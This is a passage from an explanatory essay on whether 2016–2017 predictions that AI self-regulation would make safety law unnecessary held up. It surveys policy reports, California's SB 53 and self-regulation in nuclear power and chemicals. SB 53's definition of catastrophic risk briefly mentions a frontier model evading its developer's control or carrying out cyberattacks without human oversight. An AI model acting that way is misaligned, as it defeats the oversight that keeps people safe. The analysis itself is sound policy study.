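# Predictions that industry self-regulation would make AI safety law unnecessary

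## What would it take for self-regulation to make AI safety law unnecessary?

Around 2016, many technology companies, computer scientists and public officials held that artificial intelligence (AI) did not yet need its own laws. They thought industry bodies, company ethics boards and existing laws would be enough for the time being. Enough time has passed to check that view, but doing so requires care because "AI law" can mean many different things, and a legislature may not pass a law for reasons unrelated to how well an industry behaves.

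The view took shape while AI was moving quickly from universities into public debate. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a program in the ImageNet contest, in which software labels photographs. Their entry revived interest in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, according to the AI Index (2019), a yearly Stanford-led survey of the field. Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress, industry growth* reports that error rates in image labelling fell from 28.5 per cent in 2010 to below 2.5 per cent by 2017. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the milestone had come a decade early. But Yoav Shoham, who conceived the AI Index, said in Stanford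 News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

Warnings about AI grew along with the results. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" and that he was coming round to "some regulatory oversight", as quoted in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks. The physicist Stephen Hawking described a similar danger in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. A milder open letter in January 2015 called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind and a research director at Microsoft among the signatories.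 In September 2016 the New York Times reported in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were planning a "self-policing organization", and that people in the industry feared regulators might step in with rules. Because the plan for self-regulation and the wish to avoid law appeared together, it is harder to tell afterwards which of them prevented legislation.

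### The terms

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through a joint body, without being legally required to. In many countries, for example, the advertising industry keeps a code for its own advertisements and rules on complaints about them. Self-regulation in AI has taken several forms. An ethics board is an internal or external group that a company appoints to advise on or review its AI work. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made at a government's request, that carries no legal penalty of its own. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model has them. A system card is a developer's published report on one system's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

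Soft law consists of principles, codes and standards that set expectations but that no court or agency can enforce directly. The A4 paper size is an example, since offices and printer makers follow the standard even though no inspector fines those who use another size. Much self-regulation is soft law, but governments write soft law too. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 proposed no new regulatory measures and promised draft guidelines instead. Tech Monitor reported that researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI between 2001 and 2019, about 90 per cent of them from the last three years of that period, though the count does not measure whether any programme changed what people did.

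Co-regulation is an arrangement in which the law sets a duty and industry helps to write the detailed rules for meeting it. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council, which doctors partly run, sets standards for training and conduct, and since 2012 doctors have had to pass a revalidation every five years to keep their licences (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, 2019). The paper treats the Council as a case of self-regulation, but co-regulation is the better name because the licence rests on a statute. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) makes the same distinction. Under co-regulation, a legislative act entrusts its objectives to recognised parties in the field and provides for what happens if they fail. Under self-regulation, the parties adopt guidelines among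 themselves and for themselves. Co-regulation therefore would not fulfil the prediction that self-regulation will make AI safety law unnecessary, since companies that draft a code for meeting a legal duty still depend on the law that imposes it.

Binding law is a statute or regulation whose breach brings a legal penalty or order. AI has always been subject to such law. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel, noted that the US Food and Drug Administration already regulated AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration regulated drones. The Federal Trade Commission had authority over consumer products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission over automated trading.

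### What counts as AI safety law

AI safety law is binding law meant to prevent severe harm from the development or release of AI models. Musk compared it to aviation safety law in a 2017 tweet, quoted by Marchant, which said that abolishing the aviation regulator would not make flying safer. Most AI safety laws concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually identify by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act uses the broader term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products.

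California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, is a clear specimen of the type. Its subject is "catastrophic risk". According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The frontier model must have played one of three parts in it:

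- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, summarizes the law as requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53* attaches a civil penalty, enforced by the state's Attorney General, without which the same text would be soft law.

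Whether the forecast came true depends on how broadly "AI safety law" is defined. If any binding rule touching AI counted, the forecast was false the day people made it, because rules on medical devices and drones were already in force, and nobody in 2016 meant to deny that they existed. A statute against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) typically punishes the person who makes or spreads the fake. It does not require a laboratory to assess whether its next model could help to build a weapon. Privacy and copyright law protect interests other than safety. An act that funds research creates no duty for developers. Senate Bill 53 has a part of this kind, which sets up a consortium to plan a computing project called CalCompute, and that part would not count if the legislature had passed it alone.

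One can also cheat in the other direction. If only a law that forbids release without a licence counted as AI safety law, then a defender of the forecast could wave away duties to publish, to assess and to report, however heavy the penalties. Those duties count when their purpose is to prevent severe harm and their breach brings a penalty.

### Not passed and not needed

People who said that self-regulation would be enough often meant both that legislatures would not pass AI safety laws and that such laws would not be needed. The first claim is a prediction that can be checked against the statute books. The second is a judgment about risk, which the statute books can't settle because a legislature can pass a law that isn't needed or fail to pass one that is.

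Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State, predicted that AI legislation would be slow to arrive, but not because self-regulation made it unnecessary. In January 2019 he expected "no comprehensive traditional regulation of AI for some time", for several reasons. AI crosses industries and the remits of agencies, and many of its risks belong to no agency. It changes faster than regulators can write rules, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. Its risks and benefits are uncertain, and governments in a technological race dislike slowing their own side. None of these reasons was that the companies were behaving well enough. Marchant called soft law a second-best solution, with which the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. If legislatures had then done nothing for twenty years, his prediction would have been correct, but that would not have strengthened the case for self-regulation.

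Musk told a meeting of US governors in July 2017 that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late", the public radio station KASU (2017) reported. He was arguing that early regulation was needed, not predicting that it would happen, so he could have been right even if no governor had ever acted on his warning.

A legislature can also pass a law that nobody needed. Marchant's forecast allowed for one exception, a law passed after a disaster, and he expected such a law to fit the problem badly. The passage of a law is therefore good evidence that legislators thought it necessary, or at least popular, but weaker evidence that it was necessary.

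Some statements opposed AI-specific law only for the time being, which makes them harder to judge as predictions. A British House of Lords committee, whose 2018 report Marchant quotes, thought general AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and recommended a voluntary code of conduct that might in time become the basis for statute. A law passed some years later does not refute that view, though it counts against anyone who expected the code to replace statute. Judging each statement therefore requires looking at its wording and at how much time passed before a law came.

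### Four tests

For self-regulation to make AI safety law unnecessary, self-regulatory bodies had to last and bind their members, and the members' resulting conduct had to be safe enough. Governments also had to pass no AI safety law, and their reason had to be that this conduct was safe enough.

| Test | Evidence that passes it | Evidence that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The bodies last | Joint bodies and ethics boards go on working, with the leading developers taking part | Bodies close, lose the members that matter, or keep the name and drop the task |
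| They bind their members | A company gives up something it wanted because of a rule | Companies break rules at no cost, or rewrite them once they begin to hurt |
| Conduct is safe enough | Independent tests and incident records indicate that severe harm is unlikely | Severe harm, serious near misses, or safeguards that outsiders easily defeat |
| Governments therefore pass no AI safety law | Legislators decline to act and give the industry's conduct as their reason | A legislature passes such a law, or fails to because of deadlock or lobbying |

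Survival is the easiest of these to observe but the weakest evidence of success, because a self-regulatory body can last for decades on membership fees and conferences. Which firms belong to it matters more. McEntaggart and colleagues cite schemes that failed simply because too few firms joined, including the self-regulation of food marketing to children.

It is harder to establish that self-regulation binds companies. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the legal and economic literature, explains that lawyers do not take the "self" literally. The term implies some collective constraint, short of direct government control, that produces outcomes firms would not reach by acting individually in the market. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence, since a company can keep a promise not to sell a product it never meant to sell. Better evidence would be a case where a rule led a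 company to delay a release, refuse a contract or abandon a project that it wanted. Because a firm whose product is late for technical reasons may be glad to credit its safety policy, records made at the time are more reliable than later explanations.

Rules can bind companies even if no court enforces them. Ogus ranks rules from most to least legal force: rules backed by formal sanctions, codes that apply unless the offender can justify acting differently, norms whose breach leads to ostracism, and purely voluntary standards. Expulsion from a body that a company needs could hurt it as much as a fine. Marchant adds that outsiders can enforce soft law indirectly. Insurers can make compliance a condition of cover, funders can make it a condition of grants, and a government can treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice. In that last case, enforcement relies on binding law, so self-regulation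 is only partly responsible for the result.

Even if every firm follows the industry's rules, its conduct may not be safe enough, because the rules may be weak. McEntaggart and colleagues found that industry-defined standards for marketing food and alcohol tended to be weak. They also report an argument in defence of such standards, that small improvements by many firms may do more good than large improvements by a few. This is reasonable where harm adds up gradually, but much less so where one incident at one firm could kill a great many people, because the careful firms cannot make up for the careless one.

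Economic theory also gives a reason for doubt. According to Ogus, a firm's internal quality standards need no legal enforcement when suppliers compete, consumers have adequate information, and there are no externalities (costs that fall on people outside the transaction). Catastrophic harm from an AI model fails the last condition almost by definition, because most of its victims would not be the developer's customers and could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Self-regulation might still work, since a company may fear ruin or have a conscience, but the case for it cannot rely on ordinary market pressure.

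The absence of catastrophe does not prove that self-regulation is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry's conduct carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, independently of other years. The chance of ten years without one would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would still be about 35 per cent. A decade without catastrophe is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would accept from an airline or a dam. Most of the evidence has to come from near misses and independent tests, though critics of the industry should not count a test that reveals a dangerous capability as a harm in itself. Reasonable people will differ on how much risk calls for law.

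The test about governments is met only if they decline to legislate because self-regulation is adequate. AI100 noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against having their services designated as critical to the economy, because they feared this could lead to regulation. If such lobbying or a divided legislature blocks a law, its absence doesn't show that self-regulation made it unnecessary. Good evidence would be a committee report or a floor debate in which legislators examined the industry's own arrangements and found them adequate.

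Self-regulation also sometimes works because the state threatens to regulate if industry does not improve. McEntaggart and colleagues call this threat a "shadow of authority", and Ogus cites studies in which self-regulatory bodies became aggressive only when they saw such a threat. McEntaggart and colleagues add that monitoring without an explicit threat may work even better. If AI companies restrained themselves because they expected regulation otherwise, the prediction that safety law would be unnecessary would be literally correct, but the credible prospect of law would still have been necessary.

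Governments also differ in how far an industry's good conduct could persuade them not to legislate. The European institutions agreed in 2003 that the Commission would consider proposing legislation if an industry failed to observe its own rules, and that self-regulation and co-regulation would not be used where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Under a principle like that, an industry might behave very well and still be regulated by statute. In the United States, Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. It could in principle remove the states' AI safety laws without replacing them, which would leave the country with no AI safety law even if no legislator had concluded that the companies were governing themselves well.

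## Who said in 2016 and 2017 that AI did not need new law, and what exactly did they claim?

Opponents of new AI law in 2016 and 2017 made four different claims: that it was too early for law, that a law on AI in general made no sense, that existing law already covered the risks, and that the industry could police itself. Only the last claim is about self-regulation, since someone could make any of the other three without trusting the companies.

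### Too early

The White House gave the best-documented version of the view that law should wait. In June 2016 its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the country should prepare for AI (OSTP, 2016), and it received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry (Felten and Lyons, 2016). *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) set out the administration's conclusions that October. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, wrote that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". It presented this as the general consensus of respondents rather than its own finding, but it evidently did not disagree, since it recommended no AI statute.

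The evidence for a consensus is weak. The council's footnote cites the announcement by Felten and Lyons, which gives the number of responses but not how many expressed each opinion. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the responses, which are an odd sample. Respondents included the US Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of more than three million businesses, a truck driver who expected to lose the job to automation, and someone who wrote only that the government should use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. One citizen asked for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain.

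Opponents of regulation did not find a consensus in the responses either. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, written for the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, complained that many comments called for precautionary intervention, mostly out of fear of discrimination and inequality. Both readings could be right, because a person can oppose broad regulation of AI and still want a rule against biased algorithms. But then the respondents agreed on much less than "consensus" suggests.

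The council's own view was that long-term concerns about machines far more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and pay for research on how to manage more capable systems. That argument holds only if the danger is far enough away for the research to come first. The council wrote in its covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. But its report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, not long after those 20 years end.

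The people most worried about such machines did not object. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, because the council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it. In 2016, people could therefore take the risk seriously and still oppose immediate legislation.

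The council also wanted the government to notice if the position changed, so it recommended that federal officials track milestones in AI and that companies keep the government informed of their progress, including how likely they were to reach a milestone soon. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. This was a sensible way to hold a "not yet" position, but it depended on companies volunteering information that might get them regulated.

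Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, also thought general controls premature in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017). They were discussing the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines become far more capable than humans and begin to change the world unpredictably. They considered it too speculative to justify "governmental or even self-imposed controls" that would slow AI as a whole. They therefore rejected general self-regulation as well as general law.

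They did not oppose all new law. They wanted nations to explore a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which choose targets and fire without human input, and cited the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. They also proposed "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI programs that would keep the first within set limits. Their example of the problem was a driverless car that learns to speed from other drivers.

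Their main reason for calm was that machines have no goals or motivations of their own, and so will not misbehave when given more autonomy the way a released prisoner might. The example is hard to reconcile with this, because the speeding car breaks the law without wanting to, as a result of what it has learned. If harmful behaviour can arise this way, the absence of motives offers little protection, and the case for waiting has to depend on the machines' limited abilities instead.

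### Not AI in general

The Stanford study panel known as AI100 rejected one set of rules, or one new institution, for every use of AI, though later readers have often taken it to claim more. In *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)*, part of its September 2016 report, the panel wrote that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between domains. In the next sentence, the panel said that various industries would need their own appropriate regulations over time. It added that the government would need enough expertise to scrutinise the technology and to write regulations where necessary.

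The panel also predicted that the United States would probably not address AI comprehensively in the near term, "given the present structure of American administrative law". It based this on how US agencies divide authority by product and market, an obstacle that Marchant also named, and not on the good behaviour of companies.

Press coverage made the panel sound more opposed to regulation than it was. In *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article, John Markoff reported that the panel thought it would be "impossible" to regulate AI, but the panel's sentence, which he then quoted, said "misguided". Peter Stone, a computer scientist on the panel, denied in the same article that the panel opposed all regulation: "We're saying that there is a right way and a wrong way."

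The AI100 panel's sentence about misguided regulation has little bearing on AI safety law, because the panel studied life in a typical North American city up to 2030, including transport, health care, education and employment. It left out military uses and superintelligent machines. Stone told Markoff that leaving out superintelligent machines "was a conscious decision not to give credence" to the idea.

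The regulation that the panel described as good had legal force. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* draws on *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), in which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how companies handled privacy in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies developed a "compliance mentality" that discouraged both innovation and strong privacy protection. They focused on avoiding fines and took little responsibility for privacy beyond that.

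The United States and Germany did better. Their laws set broader and more ambiguous goals but combined them with tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement. Companies had to work out for themselves how to meet the goals, so they hired professional privacy staff, consulted outsiders and adapted as technology changed. Because they also had to disclose what they did, campaigners and journalists could hold them to account, in court and in public. This made privacy matter to company boards, which then spent more on it.

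The panel wanted AI regulators to encourage the same cycle. A comparison of five countries cannot show that the style of the law caused the difference, since Spain and Germany differ in many other ways. Still, the passage shows that the panel favoured something closer to co-regulation than to detailed command or self-regulation alone. The companies' own efforts depended on a legal mandate and on someone enforcing it. A law that required an AI developer to write and publish its own safety plan, and punished it for breaking the law's requirements, would fit the panel's description rather well.

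### Existing law is enough

The people whose consensus the White House reported thought that the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient, and that agencies should adapt it as AI arrived. The National Science and Technology Council similarly advised that when a risk falls under existing regulation, officials should start by asking whether the current rules already deal with it or need changing.

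In practice this could mean a good deal of regulation. The council's main examples were drones and self-driving cars. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small commercial drones, which took effect in August 2016, allowed flights only in daylight, below 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. For cars, the Department of Transportation issued guidance with a 15-point safety assessment and discussed new legal powers that the road-safety agency might seek. Anyone who cited these arrangements in 2016 was relying on public regulators who could ground an aircraft or recall a car.

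The council also acknowledged that the car industry had no system like commercial aviation's for sharing data on incidents and near misses, and that only fatal car crashes were consistently reported. It asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry on better data.

The difficulty is greater for general-purpose models, because no agency certifies them the way the aviation agency certifies aircraft. The Chamber of Commerce came close to admitting this. Its submission to OSTP said that many of its members were working on or would rely on technology that "goes beyond any existing regulatory or legislative framework". The Chamber concluded that it should help prevent "unnecessary regulatory obstacles". But if a technology goes beyond every existing framework, existing law cannot make it safe.

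Other trade and professional bodies also asked for caution in terms that are hard to disagree with. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, published principles for AI policy in 2017. In a filing to the US government the next year, ITI (2018) urged officials to evaluate existing tools and use caution before adopting laws, regulations or taxes that might "inadvertently or unnecessarily impede" responsible AI. A company could accept this wording and still support almost any later statute, or oppose almost any statute by calling it unnecessary. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was blunter about the risks than about the law. FedScoop reported that the center asked the White House to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI could eradicate the human race.

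Doctors who expected to use AI were more open to supervision. The American College of Radiology suggested to OSTP that regulatory oversight, combined with certification by professional associations, could ensure the safety of AI in medical imaging. Radiologists, at least, already worked under public regulators and did not treat them as a threat to the technology.

### The industry can police itself

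Much of the talk about self-regulation began with the plan for a self-policing body described in Markoff's article. His sources told him that the five companies behind it had modelled it on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and non-governmental organisations work on free expression and privacy. The group did not yet have a name, and its members had not settled what it would do or say. Alphabet's DeepMind had asked to take part separately. The group became the Partnership on AI.

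Nobody from the five companies told Markoff on the record that the new body would make law unnecessary. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, said the opposite: "There is a role for government and we respect that." He did complain that policy often lags behind technology. The idea that the companies hoped to forestall regulation came from Markoff's account of their worries. In *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines*, a columnist for MIT Sloan Management Review read Markoff as inferring that the companies wanted to head off government rules as much as to protect the world. This is plausible, since companies usually dislike regulation, but it is an inference about their motives.

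Thierer and colleagues openly argued for self-regulation. They supported "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that society should deal with problems if they arise. Their ten-point checklist for policymakers included relying on existing law, giving insurance markets and competitors time to respond, and pushing for industry self-regulation. They described reliance on self-regulation, best practices and codes of conduct as "perhaps the most important" of their recommendations.

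They had in mind a multistakeholder system in which experts from companies, universities and government would negotiate codes, watch for problems and propose solutions, rather than one in which companies were left entirely alone. They thought this was already working, and cited codes that the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission had helped develop for facial recognition, online advertising and other technologies. They said the Partnership on AI and the professional societies of computer scientists and engineers could write more.

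Thierer and colleagues treated lawsuits as an important backstop to industry codes. Someone injured by an AI product could sue under the law of product defects, negligence or contract. They also accepted "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems", but their threshold was high. In a footnote, they wrote that a technology may warrant more regulatory attention when the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Taken literally, this would exclude a 5 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, because 5 per cent is not highly probable. Lawsuits also do little about that kind of risk, since a court can compensate victims only after the harm, and only if the company has enough money.

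They acknowledged dangers in their own proposal. Informal governance could become a "soft tyranny", in which agencies use threats to get what no statute allows them to demand, or a network for trading favours, dominated by the strongest interests. They correctly replied that traditional regulators face the same dangers, but conceded that capture of an informal body might be harder to see and reverse.

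### The reasons behind the forecast

Nearly all of these writers noted that AI has no stable definition. The National Science and Technology Council observed that people tend to think a problem requires AI until someone solves it, and then see the solution as routine data processing. A law covering "artificial intelligence" might therefore include spam filters or miss the next important method. This is a good objection to a law on AI as such. It has less force against a law that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or to developers whose products could cause a defined kind of catastrophe, because legislators can write those limits without defining intelligence.

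The argument that risks differ by sector depended on what AI could do at the time. A program that read X-rays could not drive a car, so it was reasonable to leave one to medical regulators and the other to road-safety regulators. The council saw a "broad chasm" between such narrow systems and general AI. Thierer and colleagues expected most AI to remain specialised for the next few decades, and of no use outside its intended purpose. The argument became much weaker once a single model could write software, answer medical questions and explain chemistry. Hospital regulators can still supervise how hospitals use a general-purpose model, but no sector's regulator is responsible for the model before someone puts it to a particular use. The sector-by-sector approach was well reasoned for the AI of 2016, but became outdated as the technology changed.

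Another argument against new law was that companies understood the technology and governments did not. Thierer and colleagues feared that "possibly uninformed commissars" might audit or halt unfinished work. The council and the AI100 panel also thought the government lacked expertise, and they recommended hiring people who had it. The council wanted technical experts in senior positions when agencies made rules for AI products, and it suggested temporary staff exchanges with universities and other organisations. A lack of expertise in government can therefore justify building a competent agency as well as delaying a badly informed rule.

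The council noted that machine-learning systems can fail in unpredictable ways and that even their makers often cannot explain in simple terms why a system works. Thierer and colleagues cited this opacity to argue against proposed government audits, saying an inspector might learn little from the code. But a company's own safety reviewers face much the same problem. If nobody can reliably predict what a system will do, that weakens the case for self-regulation as well as for inspection.

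They all worried about losing useful innovation, and Thierer and colleagues gave numbers. They cited a Mercatus projection that if regulation slowed the deployment of driverless cars by 5 per cent, an additional 15,500 people would die on the roads over 31 years. A delay of 25 per cent would lead to 112,400 additional deaths over 40 years. The general point is sound, because caution can kill people too, and its victims are harder to identify. But the figures depend on the assumptions that driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers and that the regulation delaying them does nothing to make them safer still. They also concern a product whose accidents happen one at a time. If a single failure could kill a great many people, a delay that made it even slightly less likely might be worth a large loss of everyday benefits.

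Thierer and colleagues also appealed to the history of the internet. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration let the private sector lead and Congress exempted websites from liability for what their users posted, while the European Union adopted a restrictive data protection directive. By 2015, eleven of the world's twenty leading internet companies were American and none came from the European Union. Regulation may have contributed to that result, but Thierer and colleagues also reported a growing consensus that much of the gap was cultural, with Americans more tolerant of risk and failure. The liability exemption was itself an act of Congress, so the industry benefited from law as well as from government restraint.

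Bamberger and Mulligan's findings further complicate the comparison, because the AI100 panel grouped Germany with the United States as a success even though Germany was subject to the same EU directive as Spain and France. Thierer and colleagues ended their paper by quoting and agreeing with the panel's warning against regulation that stifles innovation, but the quotation stops just before the paragraphs in which the panel praised tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement.

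### The dissenters

Markoff's report angered Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of the misuse of algorithms. In a 2016 post on her blog mathbabe, *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, she objected that unnamed insiders at very powerful companies were deciding in private what counted as benefit and harm, who suffered the harm and how to measure it. "This should be an open, public discussion," she wrote. She did not ask for a statute. Her objection would apply even to a well-run industry body, because it concerns who has the right to decide.

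Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, did call for new law. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), he proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and an agency to certify the safety of AI programs. Certification would be voluntary. Developers of certified programs would have limited liability for harm, while those who sold uncertified ones would face strict liability, meaning an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Companies would have a financial reason to submit to review, and the agency would not need the power to ban anything.

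Scherer proposed regulating AI in his paper, but he acknowledged that it would be hard because AI research could be discreet, discrete, diffuse and opaque. He wrote that it needed little physical infrastructure, separate teams could design the components without coordinating, the people involved might be scattered across the world, and outsiders might not detect a harmful feature. Thierer and colleagues quoted this passage as evidence that regulation in advance might not work at all. Scherer's point about infrastructure does not fit frontier AI, which takes enormous computing power to train.

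Ryan Calo, a law professor, served on the AI100 panel, and his views show that its "misguided" sentence did not commit its members to self-regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017), he argued that ethical standards lack a hard enforcement mechanism, and that the few companies dominating AI would naturally prefer them to binding rules because they could change or ignore the standards without penalty. He also thought that talk of an AI apocalypse distracted from more immediate problems. The Mercatus Center took the other side in a paper on proposals for a public body to advise officials on AI and robotics. It accepted that AI might cause some of the problems critics described, but denied that this made "top-down, technocratic regulation" sensible.

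Elon Musk's warning to US governors in July 2017 that regulation after the event would come too late drew the most publicity. Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded to Musk's pessimism in an online broadcast, saying that people who spread doomsday scenarios were being irresponsible, but he did not address Musk's argument about timing. Oren Etzioni, one of the best-known opponents of general regulation, gave a fuller reply that September in the New York Times, in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He called Musk's view alarmist but suggested three rules of his own: an AI system should be subject to the laws that apply to its human operator, it should disclose that it is not human, and it should not keep or reveal confidential information without permission.

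AI self-regulation had barely begun, so none of the dissenters could point to a failure of it. They based their arguments on companies' incentives, the secrecy of the early meetings and the danger of waiting.

### How many made the full forecast?

The longer texts compare with the full forecast as follows.

| Text | Position on new law | Reliance on the industry's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | Not now for AI broadly; adapt existing rules | Low: public agencies protect safety |
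| AI100 | Not for AI in general; particular industries will need rules | Partial: companies need legal mandates and enforcement |
| Issues in Science and Technology | Not now across the board; explore a weapons ban | Low: general self-imposed controls are premature too |
| Thierer and colleagues | A last resort, with targeted measures for hard problems | High: self-regulation first, courts behind it |

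None of these texts predicted outright that industry self-regulation would make AI safety law unnecessary. Thierer and colleagues came closest, but they still kept a role for existing law and lawsuits, and made an exception for extreme dangers. They were mostly recommending a policy, although they called soft law "perhaps the likeliest way forward for much AI oversight". The Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council asked only for restraint in regulating AI.

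The belief that self-regulation would make AI safety law unnecessary was therefore more a hope that observers attributed to the industry than a prediction that anyone put their name to. People who said "not yet" or "not AI in general" are open to criticism only where their reasons proved wrong. Thierer and colleagues are more open to criticism because they expected codes of conduct and lawsuits to deal with most problems.

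## Had self-regulation worked in other industries?

In 2016, anyone could have checked this confidence in codes of conduct against the records of industries and professions that had already tried to govern themselves. Nuclear power, chemicals and recombinant DNA are the most useful cases because people feared serious accidents from each.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for running plants and sends teams to inspect them. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) found that safety practice before the accident had been appalling and that INPO did much to improve it.

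The book's title refers to the reason the companies cooperated. Their leaders believed that a disaster at one plant would seriously damage the whole industry, so each company had an interest in how well the others ran their reactors. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO uses this shared interest. Every year it holds a conference for the industry's senior executives. In a closed session there, it shows the chief executives a ranking of performers from best to worst, and those near the bottom have to sit among people whose businesses they are endangering.

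INPO also had a stronger threat than embarrassment, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the industry had few companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them, which presumably made it easier to spend money on safety.

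It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the accident also brought more regulation and enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a historical paper, credits both NRC reforms and reforms that began within the industry. Despite both sets of reforms, POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978.

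Every plant still needed a federal licence under INPO, so INPO is good evidence that self-regulation can add to binding law, but not that it can make binding law unnecessary.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker backing. In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

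The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check the report. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

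King and Lenox tested whether the programme could work without sanctions. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, to follow about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions each year for a plant of each size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

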